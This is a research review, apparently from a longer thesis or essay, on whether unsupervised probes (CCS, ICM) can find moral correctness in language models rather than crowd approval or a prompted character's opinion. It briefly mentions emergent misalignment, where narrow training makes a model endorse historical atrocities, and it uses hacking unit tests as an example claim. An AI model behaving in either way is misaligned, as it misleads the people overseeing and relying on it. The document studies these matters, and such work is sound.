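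Levinstein and Herrmann argue that even requiring a probe to obey all the laws of probability would not isolate truth. For any property, the probability that a sentence is true and has the property, plus the probability that it is false or lacks the property, equals 1. Further constraints, including specifically moral ones, might rule out more alternatives to truth, but consistency under negation alone rules out very few.

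### Which end is "right"

Reversing all of a probe's answers does not change the corrected loss, so CCS can at best sort questions into two groups without determining which group is "Yes". *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) notes that any completely unsupervised probe still needs a way to determine which group is which.

Burns and colleagues used the test labels to decide which way round to read each probe. They scored it both ways and reported the higher accuracy, so a probe that was right 30% of the time would count as 70% accurate. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, points out that this takes one bit of information from the test labels and makes 50% the lowest possible score. Under the same rule, untrained probes with random weights averaged 75% on some easy datasets. An unsupervised moral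 probe that scores 75% on crowdworkers' labels should therefore be compared with random probes as well as with chance.

On moral questions, the people whose labels set this one bit can be mistaken. Suppose that in 1850 someone tests a perfect correctness probe on 100 questions about slavery, using labels from respectable residents of Charleston who are wrong on 60 of them. The probe matches only 40 labels, so the rule flips it and reports 60% accuracy, even though the flipped probe answers every question incorrectly.

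A researcher could decide which end of the probe's scale means "wrong" by using a few cases that hardly anyone disputes, such as kicking a dog for fun. This also relies on human approval, but only by assuming that people are mostly right about easy cases. These cases can't show whether the probe tracks correctness or approval, because they would orient a probe for either one the same way.

Labels can also influence other choices, such as which layer to probe. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* uses the layer where CCS performs best on a set of mathematics problems, whose answers nobody disputes. A researcher who instead chose the layer by accuracy on ETHICS would get the one whose probe best predicts crowdworkers' judgments.

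Burns and colleagues also describe a way to orient the probe without labels, which they did not use in their evaluations. If the probe puts two statements in different groups, one is true and the other false, so "both are true" must be false. Whichever group the combined statement falls into is the "false" group. This method requires the model to represent combined statements properly, and even then it would orient the Charleston probe just as well. Someone who accepts that returning the wallet was right and denies that hiding the man was right will also deny that both were right.

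### What a linear probe can express

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems show only that such probes exist. Training may not find them, and they may not be expressible as linear probes. This is a possible defence of CCS, since a weighted sum of activations is unlikely to reveal whether a question has an even number of letters.

That restriction can be weak on training questions. Burns and colleagues used 600 training questions from most datasets, which produce 1,200 activations with one wording per question. Each activation in GPT-J, one of their models, contains 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe has many weights to adjust and can usually fit almost any mixture of answers to those questions. Using several wordings, as they normally did, makes this harder, but Roger still found that CCS probes overfitted. Their loss on new questions was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of a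 probe that answers 0.4 to everything.

A probe fitted to arbitrary answers would fail on new questions, so the alternatives to moral correctness that matter are properties the model itself represents. Conventional approval is very likely one of them. Linear probes trained on ETHICS already predict what crowdworkers approve of, so an unsupervised linear probe can track approval too. Requiring the probe to be linear is therefore a good way to rule out properties such as letter counts, but it does not rule out approval.

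Levinstein and Herrmann found that even linear CCS probes can reach a low loss without finding truth. They trained CCS on LLaMA 30B, using simple factual statements and their negations. The loss was between 0.002 and 0.004, but accuracy was only 53% to 56%. When they used small neural networks instead, the probes in two of the three layers learned to detect which sentence contained the negation, although normalisation should have removed that difference.

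### Contrast pairs do most of the work

CCS found accurate answers on many of Burns and colleagues' datasets. Scott Emmons, whom Farquhar and colleagues cite, argued that most of this success comes from the contrast pairs. Burns and colleagues also subtracted the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation in each pair and took the first principal component of the differences, without a consistency term. This method averaged 70.1% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for CCS.

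A short calculation explains why the results are so close. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the scores that a direction gives to the two texts in a pair. Normalisation makes both average zero, so the variance of their difference is

E[(s⁺)²] + E[(s⁻)²] − 2E[s⁺s⁻],

where E means the average over all pairs. The squared scores are large when the probe is confident, and the last part adds to the total when the two scores have opposite signs. The direction with the most variation therefore tends to be confident and consistent already.

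Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the two terms of the loss separately on Llama-2-7B, using five datasets on which CCS worked well.

| Terms in the loss | Range of average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both | 87% to 100% |
| Confidence only | 81% to 100% |
| Consistency only | 60% to 70% |

The consistency term, which was supposed to pick out truth, does poorly on its own because activations hardly vary along some directions. A probe along one of these directions outputs about 0.5 for every input, so each pair automatically adds up to about 1. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions along which activations vary a lot, and in these datasets truth was often one of them.

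Schouten and Bloem propose measuring consistency relative to the amount of variation, which gives similar accuracy and removes the dependence on random starting weights. They also expect every yes-or-no feature to be consistent under negation, so the change makes the search more reliable but not specific to truth.

Which feature CCS finds therefore depends largely on salience, meaning how prominent the feature is in the activations. For moral questions, the most prominent difference between "Yes" and "No" could be correctness, local opinion, or the mixture of agreement and pleasantness that Lu and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-14B. Farquhar and colleagues showed experimentally that a character's opinion can be prominent enough for unsupervised probes to find it instead of the right answer.

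### Listing the candidates

Collin Burns has defended the approach by arguing that a model probably represents only a few truth-like features consistently. Estimating whether a statement is true and whether a person would call it true may be useful for a model, but estimating what Bill Gates would think is much less useful unless the text mentions him. A researcher could find one such feature, search for another that is uncorrelated with it, and continue until the list was complete. Even with 1,024 candidates, ten bits of information would be enough to pick one, far less than it takes to label a dataset.

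Roger ran a search of this kind, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. After 20 rounds, accuracy had fallen only slightly. In UnifiedQA, excluding the first direction lowered it from 92% to 91%. Roger concluded that there were at least 20 good candidates, and that choosing among them would take more than a few bits of information because combinations of them often work too.

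Burns replied that the 20 directions might all reflect one feature. If all true statements sat at the point (1, 1, 1) and all false ones at (−1, −1, −1), each of the three coordinates would separate them perfectly, so three perpendicular directions would classify every statement identically. Another of Roger's results supports this reading. Removing a single direction, the difference between the average true and average false activations, reduced the accuracy of both CCS and probes trained on labels to about 50%.

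The number of distinct features therefore depends on whether the candidates ever give different answers, not on the number of directions. A set of moral questions filtered for agreement contains few questions on which they could differ.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet. This objection is especially strong for morality, because writers disagree about right and wrong far more than about whether cats are mammals. A model trained on sermons, court reports and newspapers from 1850 could predict text better by representing the views of abolitionists, planters and federal marshals, as well as those of people today.

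A short list of candidates would still be an advance. If one candidate matched opinion in 1850, another matched opinion now, and a third matched neither, researchers could examine the acts on which the third differed from the others. But to identify the third as moral correctness, they would need to know the right verdict on some of those acts or have some other way to recognise correctness.

Burns suggested one way to distinguish these features without labels. On questions too hard for any human, a feature for what people would say should give a probability close to 50%, while a feature for what the model itself has inferred could be confident. That might work for an unsolved problem in chemistry, but it would not work for moral errors that people make with confidence. Respectable people in Charleston in 1850 did not find the question about the woman in Ohio hard, so a probe that tracked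 their opinion could be just as confident as one that tracked correctness.

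## Experiments in which probes picked up a character's opinion

The theorems about contrast-consistent search (CCS) show that many different probes can have equally low loss, but they don't establish which one training will find. To find out, Farquhar and colleagues added a second yes-or-no property to questions with known answers and checked whether the probes learned the answers or the added property.

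### Random words and Alice

The experiments used Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters, and two versions of the 11-billion-parameter T5, one of which had further training to follow instructions. Each experiment trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights. For comparison, the experiments also applied two other unsupervised methods to the differences within contrast pairs: the first principal component, and k-means, which sorts the differences into two clusters.

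Most of the main results come from film reviews. Each review had two versions, one ending in "positive" and the other in "negative". On these pairs, the probes in Chinchilla recovered the review's sentiment well. Farquhar and colleagues then added the word "Banana" to the end of both versions for a random half of the reviews, and "Shed" for the other half. Accuracy on sentiment dropped to chance (50%). The principal component and k-means now sorted the reviews by the added word, as did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.

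It is surprising that CCS can learn this. Both texts in a pair end in the same word, so a probe that simply detected "Banana" would give them the same score and pay a large penalty for inconsistency. In the comments on a blog post by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, one of the researchers explains that the probe learns a combination of the inserted word and the label:

| Inserted word | Output for the "positive" text | Output for the "negative" text | Probe's answer |
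|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1 | 0 | Positive |
| Shed | 0 | 1 | Negative |

This probe has zero loss even though its answer depends only on the inserted word. Normalisation removes the difference between "positive" and "negative" texts, but it does not remove this combination, because the combination is balanced across both.

In a more realistic experiment, the prompt introduces Alice as an expert at judging film reviews and says that everyone agrees with her and copies her answers. A sentence after the review gives Alice's opinion, which is positive or negative at random. The prompt then asks "What do you think?" and ends with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". In Chinchilla, one mention of Alice's opinion was enough for all three methods to predict it accurately and to fail on the review's actual sentiment. A probe trained on labels could still recover the sentiment,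 so the activations contained both, but Alice's opinion was more prominent. A single mention was not enough in the instruction-tuned T5, but the unsupervised probes often predicted Alice's opinion when she repeated it several times.

The probes may have been tracking vocabulary rather than the simulated character Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe would get the same results by checking whether the two instances of "positive" or "negative" match. If "Banana" in the table above becomes "Alice thinks it is positive" and "Shed" becomes "Alice thinks it is negative", the output is 1 exactly when the label repeats Alice's word.

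The prompt creates two further ambiguities. If everyone copies Alice, the speaker who says "I think it is" will probably copy her too, so the probe could be tracking the likely next word. Alice's opinion would then also be the opinion of the population around her. This overlap hardly matters for film reviews, but a moral version of the experiment has to separate her opinion from the population's.

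### Alice's implied opinion

In another experiment, the task is to choose which of two topics a text is about. The prompt includes Alice's answers to three examples, but never her opinion on the test item. In the modified version, she gives wrong answers about companies, and the prompt describes her as an anti-capitalist who avoids saying "company". Half of the test texts are about companies.

In Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on texts about companies but did well on other topics. Probes from the other two methods mostly gave the correct topic. The effect did not clearly appear in either version of T5. Probes in the original T5 mostly learned to detect texts about companies, whether or not Alice's politics were mentioned, and probes in the instruction-tuned version stayed accurate.

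Matching words cannot explain the result in Chinchilla, because Alice has not yet given an opinion on the test text. But each text in the contrast pair ends by reporting Alice's choice. Given what the prompt says about her, the accurate report is that she picks the wrong topic, so a probe that tracked whether the completed sentence was true would also match her choice. This experiment is therefore weaker evidence that CCS picks up opinion rather than truth. A better version would end with a question about the text instead of a report of Alice's answer.

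Farquhar and colleagues also tested wording changes that a researcher might make without meaning to add a distractor. They used TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The unsupervised probes in Chinchilla did poorly on a plain prompt. Accuracy improved when the prompt began with instructions to take each question literally and avoid common myths, whether or not it attributed these instructions to a "Professor Smith". The other models showed less systematic differences. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such instructions shouldn't matter if the methods are detecting the model's knowledge.

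Researchers face the same choice of wording with moral questions. They could ask whether an act is wrong, whether it is wrong on reflection, or whether a wise person would call it wrong. As with the choice of layer, accuracy on crowdworkers' labels could not show which wording lets a probe find moral correctness.

Farquhar and colleagues describe in their post a failed attempt to find a group's beliefs. They wrote propositions that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, to see whether CCS would recover the beliefs of people who hold that stance. The resulting probes were inconsistent and inaccurate. The researchers suggest that there may have been a bug, that Chinchilla may have been too weak, or that the hypothesis may be wrong. Most of them still put the probability that the hypothesis is right at 90% to 95%, and one put it at 75%.

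This failure is relevant to moral probes because conventional approval is usually an unstated opinion. In the experiments where the probe did pick up Alice's opinion, the prompt contained either that opinion or a description of her politics. These experiments show that an opinion in the prompt can distract a probe, but they don't show that a background opinion from the training data can.

### A professor's answer and political leaning

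Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested more methods and more natural distractors in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026). They tested CCS, principal components, methods that prompt the model with its own earlier answers, and probes trained on labels for an easy task (comparing the sizes of numbers). They ran all the methods on base models from the Llama 3.1 family.

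In one test, researchers prompted the model with a mathematics problem, a correct solution and an incorrect one, and added that a professor had given the answer from one of the two, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the punctuation of a random solution instead shifted most methods' accuracy by 5 points or less, and changing the tense shifted it by 2 points or less for most. All three distractors divided the examples equally cleanly, so the size of the effect must depend on something else. Canavan and colleagues suggest that it depends on salience, and that the professor's opinion stands out most in the activations.

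Another test, which did not require adding anything, used political statements from LIAR, a dataset drawn from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Canavan and colleagues used statements labelled for both accuracy and political stance, with no correlation between the two labels. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the stance labels better than the accuracy labels. This was still true when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, except for ensembles that combined many principal components.

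This is closer to moral probing than the experiments with Alice are, because the distractor was already in the data and the question was explicitly about something else. Statements about abortion or immigration also have a political leaning, and an unsupervised probe trained on them to find moral correctness could easily find that leaning instead.

Canavan and colleagues also tested whether the methods are less confident about claims that have no agreed answer. They mixed solutions to mathematics problems with normative political claims, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. They wanted high scores for correct solutions, low scores for incorrect ones, and scores in between for the political claims. To measure this, they calculated how much of the variation in all the scores came from the mathematics:

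relative confidence = ½Var(G) ÷ [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

G is the set of scores for mathematics, P is the set for politics, and μ_G and μ_P are their averages. Suppose a probe scores half of the solutions 2 and the other half −2, so Var(G) is 4. If the political claims score 0.5 or −0.5 equally often, relative confidence is 2 ÷ 2.125, or 94%. If they score 1.8 or −1.8 equally often, it falls to 55%. If the two distributions were identical, it would be 50%.

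None of the unsupervised methods or the probes trained on the easy task reached 60%, though some were good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. When the two averages are equal, a value below 60% means the political scores vary at least two thirds as much as the mathematical ones. The value can also be low because the averages are far apart, as happened with CCS, which partly separated mathematics from politics.

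Collin Burns suggested that confidence could help to identify a model's own view, because a feature for human opinion should be near 50% on questions too hard for people. People cannot settle the political claims, but the scores on them were still spread widely. Canavan and colleagues treat this spread as overconfidence, whereas a moral realist could accept confident scores on such claims if they were correct. Either way, a wide spread does not show that a probe has found anything more than an opinion.

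### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) provide evidence that a character's opinion does not always hide the model's own answer, although the distractor experiments might suggest that it does. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained the name "Bob". For example, Bob accepts the answer to an addition problem only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 9 + 4 = 23 and rejects 9 + 4 = 13.

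They trained probes on prompts with Alice, using her correct answers as labels, and tested them on prompts with Bob. In the most demanding version, the training questions came from the easiest quarter of each dataset and the test questions from the hardest quarter. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true item above a random false one, and reported how much of the gap between Bob and Alice each probe recovered:

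share recovered = (probe − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained and tested on Alice's. On the hard questions these averaged 0.53 and 0.87. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, scored 0.79, recovering about three quarters of the gap. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, it recovered 89% of the gap. The models therefore represented the correct answer while giving Bob's. This was clearest in the middle layers, and probes in later layers sometimes matched Bob's answer instead.

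Unsupervised methods did better when the training data excluded Bob. CCS recovered 54% of the gap when Mallen and colleagues trained it on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when they trained it on all questions from both characters. The principal-component method recovered 54% and 36%, respectively. This is a problem for moral probes because models learn from text written by people who disagree about morality, and nobody can exclude the mistaken views from a collection of moral questions without first deciding who is right.

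Mallen and colleagues could measure all this because they knew the right answers from arithmetic and had written the rule that makes Bob wrong. In a moral version, someone would have to choose Alice's verdicts. Suppose hers came from the ETHICS dataset and Bob's were those of respectable people in Charleston in 1850. If a probe trained on prompts naming Alice still reported her verdicts when the prompt named Bob, it would be tracking something that does not change with the character. That could be moral correctness, but it could also be present-day opinion, which the model would have learned thoroughly before fine-tuning. Swapping the two names would show whether the fine-tuning had produced the result, but not which of those two explanations was right.

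### The assistant as a character

Alice and Bob appear only when a prompt mentions them, but a chat model also has a default character, the helpful assistant, which its developers trained it to produce. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes the Persona Selection Model, a theory that this training selects and refines one of the many characters the model learned from its original training text. If the theory is right, a chat model's moral judgments are also a character's judgments.

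Researchers can find directions for characters much as they find directions for truth. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method starts from a plain-language description of a trait and takes the difference between two groups' average activations. Adding the resulting vector strengthens the trait, and subtracting it suppresses the trait.

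In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to locate the assistant among other characters. They instructed three chat models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, collected up to 1,200 responses for each role, and averaged the activations over the responses that were sufficiently in character. The roles varied most along a line with fantastical characters at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default assistant was almost at the consultants' end of this line and nearer the middle on the other main lines of variation.

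Adding the direction from the average role to the assistant also changed how base models, which have had no training as an assistant, described themselves. They called themselves therapists or consultants more often and claimed a religious or spiritual purpose less often. The assistant therefore seems to inherit a good deal from particular kinds of people in the training text. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues also found that the models drifted away from the assistant during emotional conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. A moral probe used in such a conversation might be reading the activations of a somewhat different character from the one it was trained on, but the researchers did not test moral probes.

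Characters that hold particular ethical theories have been harder to isolate. In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) gave three chat models statements typical of 14 kinds of people, five of them defined by an ethical position such as utilitarianism or moral nihilism. The models' activations for these groups differed substantially only in the last third of the layers. In the last layer of Llama 3 8B, the ethical groups shared 17.6% of the positions in the activation vector, the largest overlap of any category, while the political groups had more positions unique to each group. The models processed these statements but did not role-play the people who might make them, so the differences may partly reflect topic and wording.

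*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) tested whether persona vectors for Kantian and utilitarian characters steer a model towards the matching theory instead of its rival. In the main experiment, the difference stayed below the study's threshold across 32 situations. In the one setting that reached the threshold, the Kantian vector mostly lowered the utilitarian score, and the utilitarian vector had little effect. So a direction named after an ethical theory may not represent anything specific to that theory.

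### Whose standpoint a moral direction carries

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, tested directly whether a moral probe's output changes with the character. They trained probes on thousands of matched pairs of uncontroversial acts, such as truthfully telling a supervisor that one is sick and lying about being sick. The training prompts assigned no character. Without changing the probes, they then instructed Llama 3.1 8B to respond as an American liberal Democrat or as an American conservative Republican.

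On new uncontroversial acts, the probes were about 99% accurate when the model had no assigned character, and accuracy stayed high when it played the liberal or the conservative. On 300 acts covering 30 disputed topics, such as abortion, gun ownership and labour unions, the probes' results depended heavily on the character. Across three kinds of probe, the median probability that a conservative act was acceptable ranged from 3% to 21% when the model played the liberal, and from 67% to 97% when it played the conservative. The probabilities for liberal acts shifted the other way.

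When the model was assigned no character, the probes rated nearly all of the liberal acts acceptable, which fits the model's tendency to endorse liberal positions by default. A moral direction in this model classifies uncontroversial acts the way both political characters would, and disputed acts roughly the way the character being played would.

Another explanation is that the probes picked up the answer the model was about to give. Kozlowski and colleagues read the activation at the last token before the response, where the model may already represent that answer. The model could also represent a separate verdict on the act that does not change with the character. Training would not have steered the probes toward that verdict rather than the assistant's answer, because no character was assigned and the two would have matched on nearly every act.

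Sturgeon and colleagues found that truth probes barely moved when Llama 3.3 70B played historical figures, but they read the activation at the end of the statement instead. That difference might account for some of the disagreement between the studies. The rest might depend on whether the claims are still disputed. Kozlowski and colleagues tested disputed claims, such as whether there was massive fraud in the 2020 election, while the claims in the other study, such as that light travels through an ether, are no longer in dispute. The fact that one study concerned morality and the other facts is not enough to explain the disagreement, because Kozlowski and colleagues' truth probes also shifted with the political character.

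Training can also change a model more than a prompt does. Sturgeon and colleagues scored claims on a scale from false (0) to true (1). Ordinary role-play training added 0.05 to the scores of false claims that the character believed, while a more intensive method, which trains a character's whole outlook into the model, added 0.12. The researchers also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow examples of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. It added 0.28 to the scores of false claims about historical evils, including claims that endorsed people who had committed atrocities. Training as an assistant is extensive too, and it may likewise change what a model represents as right and not only what it says.

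One way to find out would be to fit a moral direction to the same labels in models that differ only in the ethics their developers trained into them. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) trained models on written principles based on rival ethical theories, and measured how often each model agreed with statements typical of each theory. This study covered only behaviour, but similar models would suit a probe study. If the resulting directions classified disputed acts differently, each would reflect its own assistant's moral views.

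### A moral version of the Alice experiment

Of these experiments, the one by Kozlowski and colleagues is closest to a moral version of the Alice experiment, but they trained all their probes on labels. The design below uses unsupervised probes and separates Alice's opinion from matching words and from the opinion of those around her.

The main material is 1,600 short acts from the commonsense part of ETHICS, half with the label "wrong" and half with the label "acceptable". Each text describes an act, asks a question about it and ends in "Yes" or "No". For half of the acts the question is "Is this morally wrong?", and for the other half it is "Is this morally acceptable?", so that "Yes" does not always condemn the act. The researcher normalises activations separately for the two questions. The conditions differ only in the sentence between the act and the question:

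| Condition | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|
| Plain | None |
| Word only | The last word in Alice's crossword was "wrong" / "acceptable". |
| Stated opinion | Alice thinks this is wrong / acceptable. |
| Opinion in other words | Alice would be ashamed to do this. / Alice would happily do this herself. |
| Town's opinion | Most people in Alice's town think this is wrong / acceptable. |
| Alice against the town | Alice thinks this is wrong, but most people in her town think it is acceptable. / The reverse. |

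Within each label, a random half of the acts get the first version of the sentence and the rest get the second. The prompt does not call Alice an expert or mention anyone copying her. In the last condition, half of the texts give the town's opinion first, in case probes tend to pick up whichever opinion comes last.

The researcher trains the probe on 1,200 acts, tests it on the other 400 with the same balance, and calculates two scores. *Common-verdict accuracy* is the share of test acts on which the probe agrees with the ETHICS label. *Opinion accuracy* is the share on which it agrees with the inserted sentence, using Alice's opinion where she and the town disagree. The label and the inserted opinion are independent, so a probe that perfectly tracks one should score 50% on the other. With 400 test acts, chance will usually move a score of 50% by less than 5 points.

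An unsupervised probe also needs an orientation, meaning a choice of which side counts as positive. Another 50 acts, on which the inserted opinion agrees with the label, can determine this without favouring either target. In the last condition, Alice's side is the one that agrees with the label on these acts.

If opinion accuracy is as high for the crossword as for Alice's stated opinion, the probe is probably responding to matching words. If it is high only when the sentence expresses an opinion, and stays high when that opinion is reworded, the probe is responding to what Alice thinks. When Alice and the town disagree, an opinion accuracy near 100% means the probe's output tracks Alice's opinion, and one near 0% means it tracks the town's.

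Testing whether probes pick up Alice's implied opinion requires a separate set of 800 acts. Every prompt in this set states that Alice believes people must obey the law, whatever it says, but doesn't give her opinion of the act itself. In 200 of the acts, someone breaks a law for a reason that most people now accept, like the woman in Ohio who hid a man escaping slavery. In another 200, someone obeys a law that most people now consider unjust, like a marshal who returned such a man to his owner. Alice disagrees with most people about all 400 of these acts. She agrees with them about the other 400, half of which are ordinary crimes, such as stealing a bicycle, and half ordinary lawful acts, such as paying a parking fine. The researcher uses some of the acts they agree on to orient the probe. Once oriented, a probe that merely detects lawbreaking would match Alice's verdict on all 800 acts,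 so the researcher also trains probes on the same acts without the sentence about Alice. If those probes match her verdicts just as often, the original ones were probably detecting lawbreaking rather than Alice's opinion.

The experiment should use a base model and the assistant trained from it, such as the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. For each model, the researcher would train 50 CCS probes with different starting weights, and also run principal component analysis and k-means, at two layers chosen in advance. Sensible choices are the middle layer, where Mallen and colleagues found answers that depended less on the character, and a layer three quarters of the way through, where Kozlowski and colleagues found that the character had strong effects. A probe trained on the ETHICS labels would give a ceiling, and probes with random weights would give a floor.

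Finally, the researcher can repeat the stated-opinion condition with several hundred acts on which people are almost evenly divided. These acts have no common verdict, so only opinion accuracy applies. Kozlowski and colleagues' results suggest that opinion accuracy will be higher on these acts than on the ETHICS acts, at least in the assistant. If it is higher only in the assistant and not in the base model, training as an assistant may have made the model's moral representations more sensitive to the opinions of the people in the prompt.

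## Eliciting moral judgments from base models without labels

The loss for contrast-consistent search (CCS) scores each question separately, so a probe can match abolitionists' judgment of one act and planters' judgment of another without increasing the loss. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) proposed internal coherence maximization (ICM), a label-free method that connects the questions. ICM takes a set of unlabelled claims and searches for true-or-false labels that a base model can easily predict from one another.

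### How ICM scores and searches

To score a set of labels, ICM hides one label at a time. The model reads all the other claims with their labels, then the claim whose label is missing, and assigns a probability to that label. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the mutual predictability:

P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled claims)

D is the labelled dataset, xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ is its label. The sum is high when the labels seem to follow a single rule that the model can infer from examples.

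"Label everything true" is also such a rule. To discourage it, ICM subtracts a penalty I(D), which counts pairs of labels that contradict each other, such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" both being true. The total score is

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D),

where α is a weight, usually 50. The researcher has to specify which labels contradict each other.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

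1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (cheating on a program's automatic checks) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 cannot both be true, and neither can claims 3 and 4. With invented probabilities, the scores might be:

| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
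|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.20 | −6.44 | 0 | −321.9 |
| All true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

The penalty is 4 because the formula counts each of the two contradictory pairs in both orders. Among the three consistent labellings, the one that favours honesty and correct code scores highest by a wide margin. But "all true" scores even higher, because a penalty of 4 is small when α is 50. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly.

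The search starts with about eight randomly labelled claims. At each step it picks a claim, assigns the label with the highest probability under the model, given the labels so far, and checks for contradictions. If two labels contradict each other, it tries the consistent combinations and chooses the one with the highest score. It keeps any change that raises the total score. If a change lowers the score by d, it keeps the change with probability exp(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that starts at 10 and falls during the search. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the start and about a 2% chance after a thousand steps. This technique, simulated annealing, lets the search move away from a poor early set of labels.

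Identifying the "true" group is easier with ICM than with CCS, because the model already associates the word "True" with some claims more than others. When Wen and colleagues started the search with entirely wrong labels, accuracy on TruthfulQA's questions about popular misconceptions fell only moderately. Llama 3.1 70B reached 90.9% on that dataset after training on ICM's labels and 92.0% after training on the correct labels. The best CCS probe reached 63.0%.

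### Output probabilities and activations

ICM uses the probabilities that a model assigns to its next word and doesn't read activations directly. It is still relevant to what moral probes track, because the model computes those probabilities from an activation. The difference between the log-probabilities of "True" and "False" is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final activation after rescaling. That difference is therefore the output of a linear probe whose weights the model learned in its original training.

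In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues also tested a version of mutual predictability that trains a probe on activations. It did about as well as CCS, and they suggest that both methods mainly look for a direction that separates the examples by a wide margin. If so, ICM is likely to find the same sort of prominent feature as CCS.

Shrivastava and colleagues also doubt that mutual predictability explains ICM's success. On two of Wen and colleagues' datasets, they trained a model on its own first answers after removing the contradictions, and this worked almost as well as training on correct labels. They had trouble reproducing ICM. On one dataset, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search finished.

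### Finding a prominent concept

Wen and colleagues designed one task that ICM should fail. In each pair of poems, they labeled the one that mentioned the sun as better, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. The rule was simple and consistent, but it had nothing to do with what the model had learned about good poems. ICM therefore needs a concept that is already salient to the model. If moral correctness were as obscure to a base model as the sun rule, ICM would miss it, and could still score well on moral benchmarks by finding conventional approval.

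It could also find some other moral contrast. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, who was replicating the method, reports running it on everyday moral dilemmas and repeatedly asking the model to explain its labels. The explanations settled on a contrast between restraint, self-care and keeping to one's principles on one side, and assertive, duty-bound risk-taking on the other. Either side can be right, depending on the dilemma. This was one informal run, and a model's explanation of its labels may not describe what produced them.

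*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that ICM can recover a population's opinion. Without survey data, ICM labeled claims such as "The majority of Republicans would answer this question as…" The labels from Llama 3.1 70B matched the surveys 90% of the time for Republicans, 89% for Democrats and 76% for Independents. When the chat version of the model received these labels as examples, it predicted the parties' answers to new questions with 81.9% accuracy, compared with 81.0% with examples from the surveys and 69.5% with no examples. For 13 countries, the corresponding figures were 71.7%, 71.2% and 63.9%.

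Republicans and Democrats disagree about many of these questions, so ICM can find coherent labels for conflicting outlooks, depending on whose opinion the prompt specifies. A typical prompt for a moral benchmark doesn't specify whose opinion to use. The search still has to produce labels from some standpoint, and the score is highest for the one that makes the labels most predictable.

Mahbub and colleagues found that examples with equally accurate but less coherent labels lowered accuracy on the party questions by about eight points. But the most coherent labels were not always the most accurate. For Nigeria, fixing four labels to the survey's answers raised accuracy by about 33 points but lowered the coherence score. They suggest that the model's training text represents some populations poorly. If so, the coherent opinion that ICM first found may have been that of another population.

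### Results on moral benchmarks

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei ran ICM on the base models Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 13B. They sampled 2,024 yes-or-no items from the Norm Bank and 1,024 from each of the four parts of ETHICS other than virtue. For comparison, they asked the base models and their chat versions for direct answers, gave the chat versions many human-labelled examples, and trained models on human labels.

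On the Norm Bank, ICM's labels matched the crowd's at least 81% of the time in every model. Without ICM, the smaller Llama base model was barely above chance and the larger one reached about 75%. ICM also beat the chat models, even when those models received human-labelled examples. Training on ICM's labels worked slightly better than training on human labels in three of the four models.

The gains on ETHICS varied by part:

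| Part of ETHICS | Model | Base model's direct answers | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 86% |
| Commonsense morality | Mistral 7B | 67% | 96% |
| Deontology and justice | Llama 3.1 8B | about 58% | about 80% |
| Utilitarianism | Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 60% |
| Utilitarianism | Mistral 7B | 49% | 60% |
| Utilitarianism | Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 82% |

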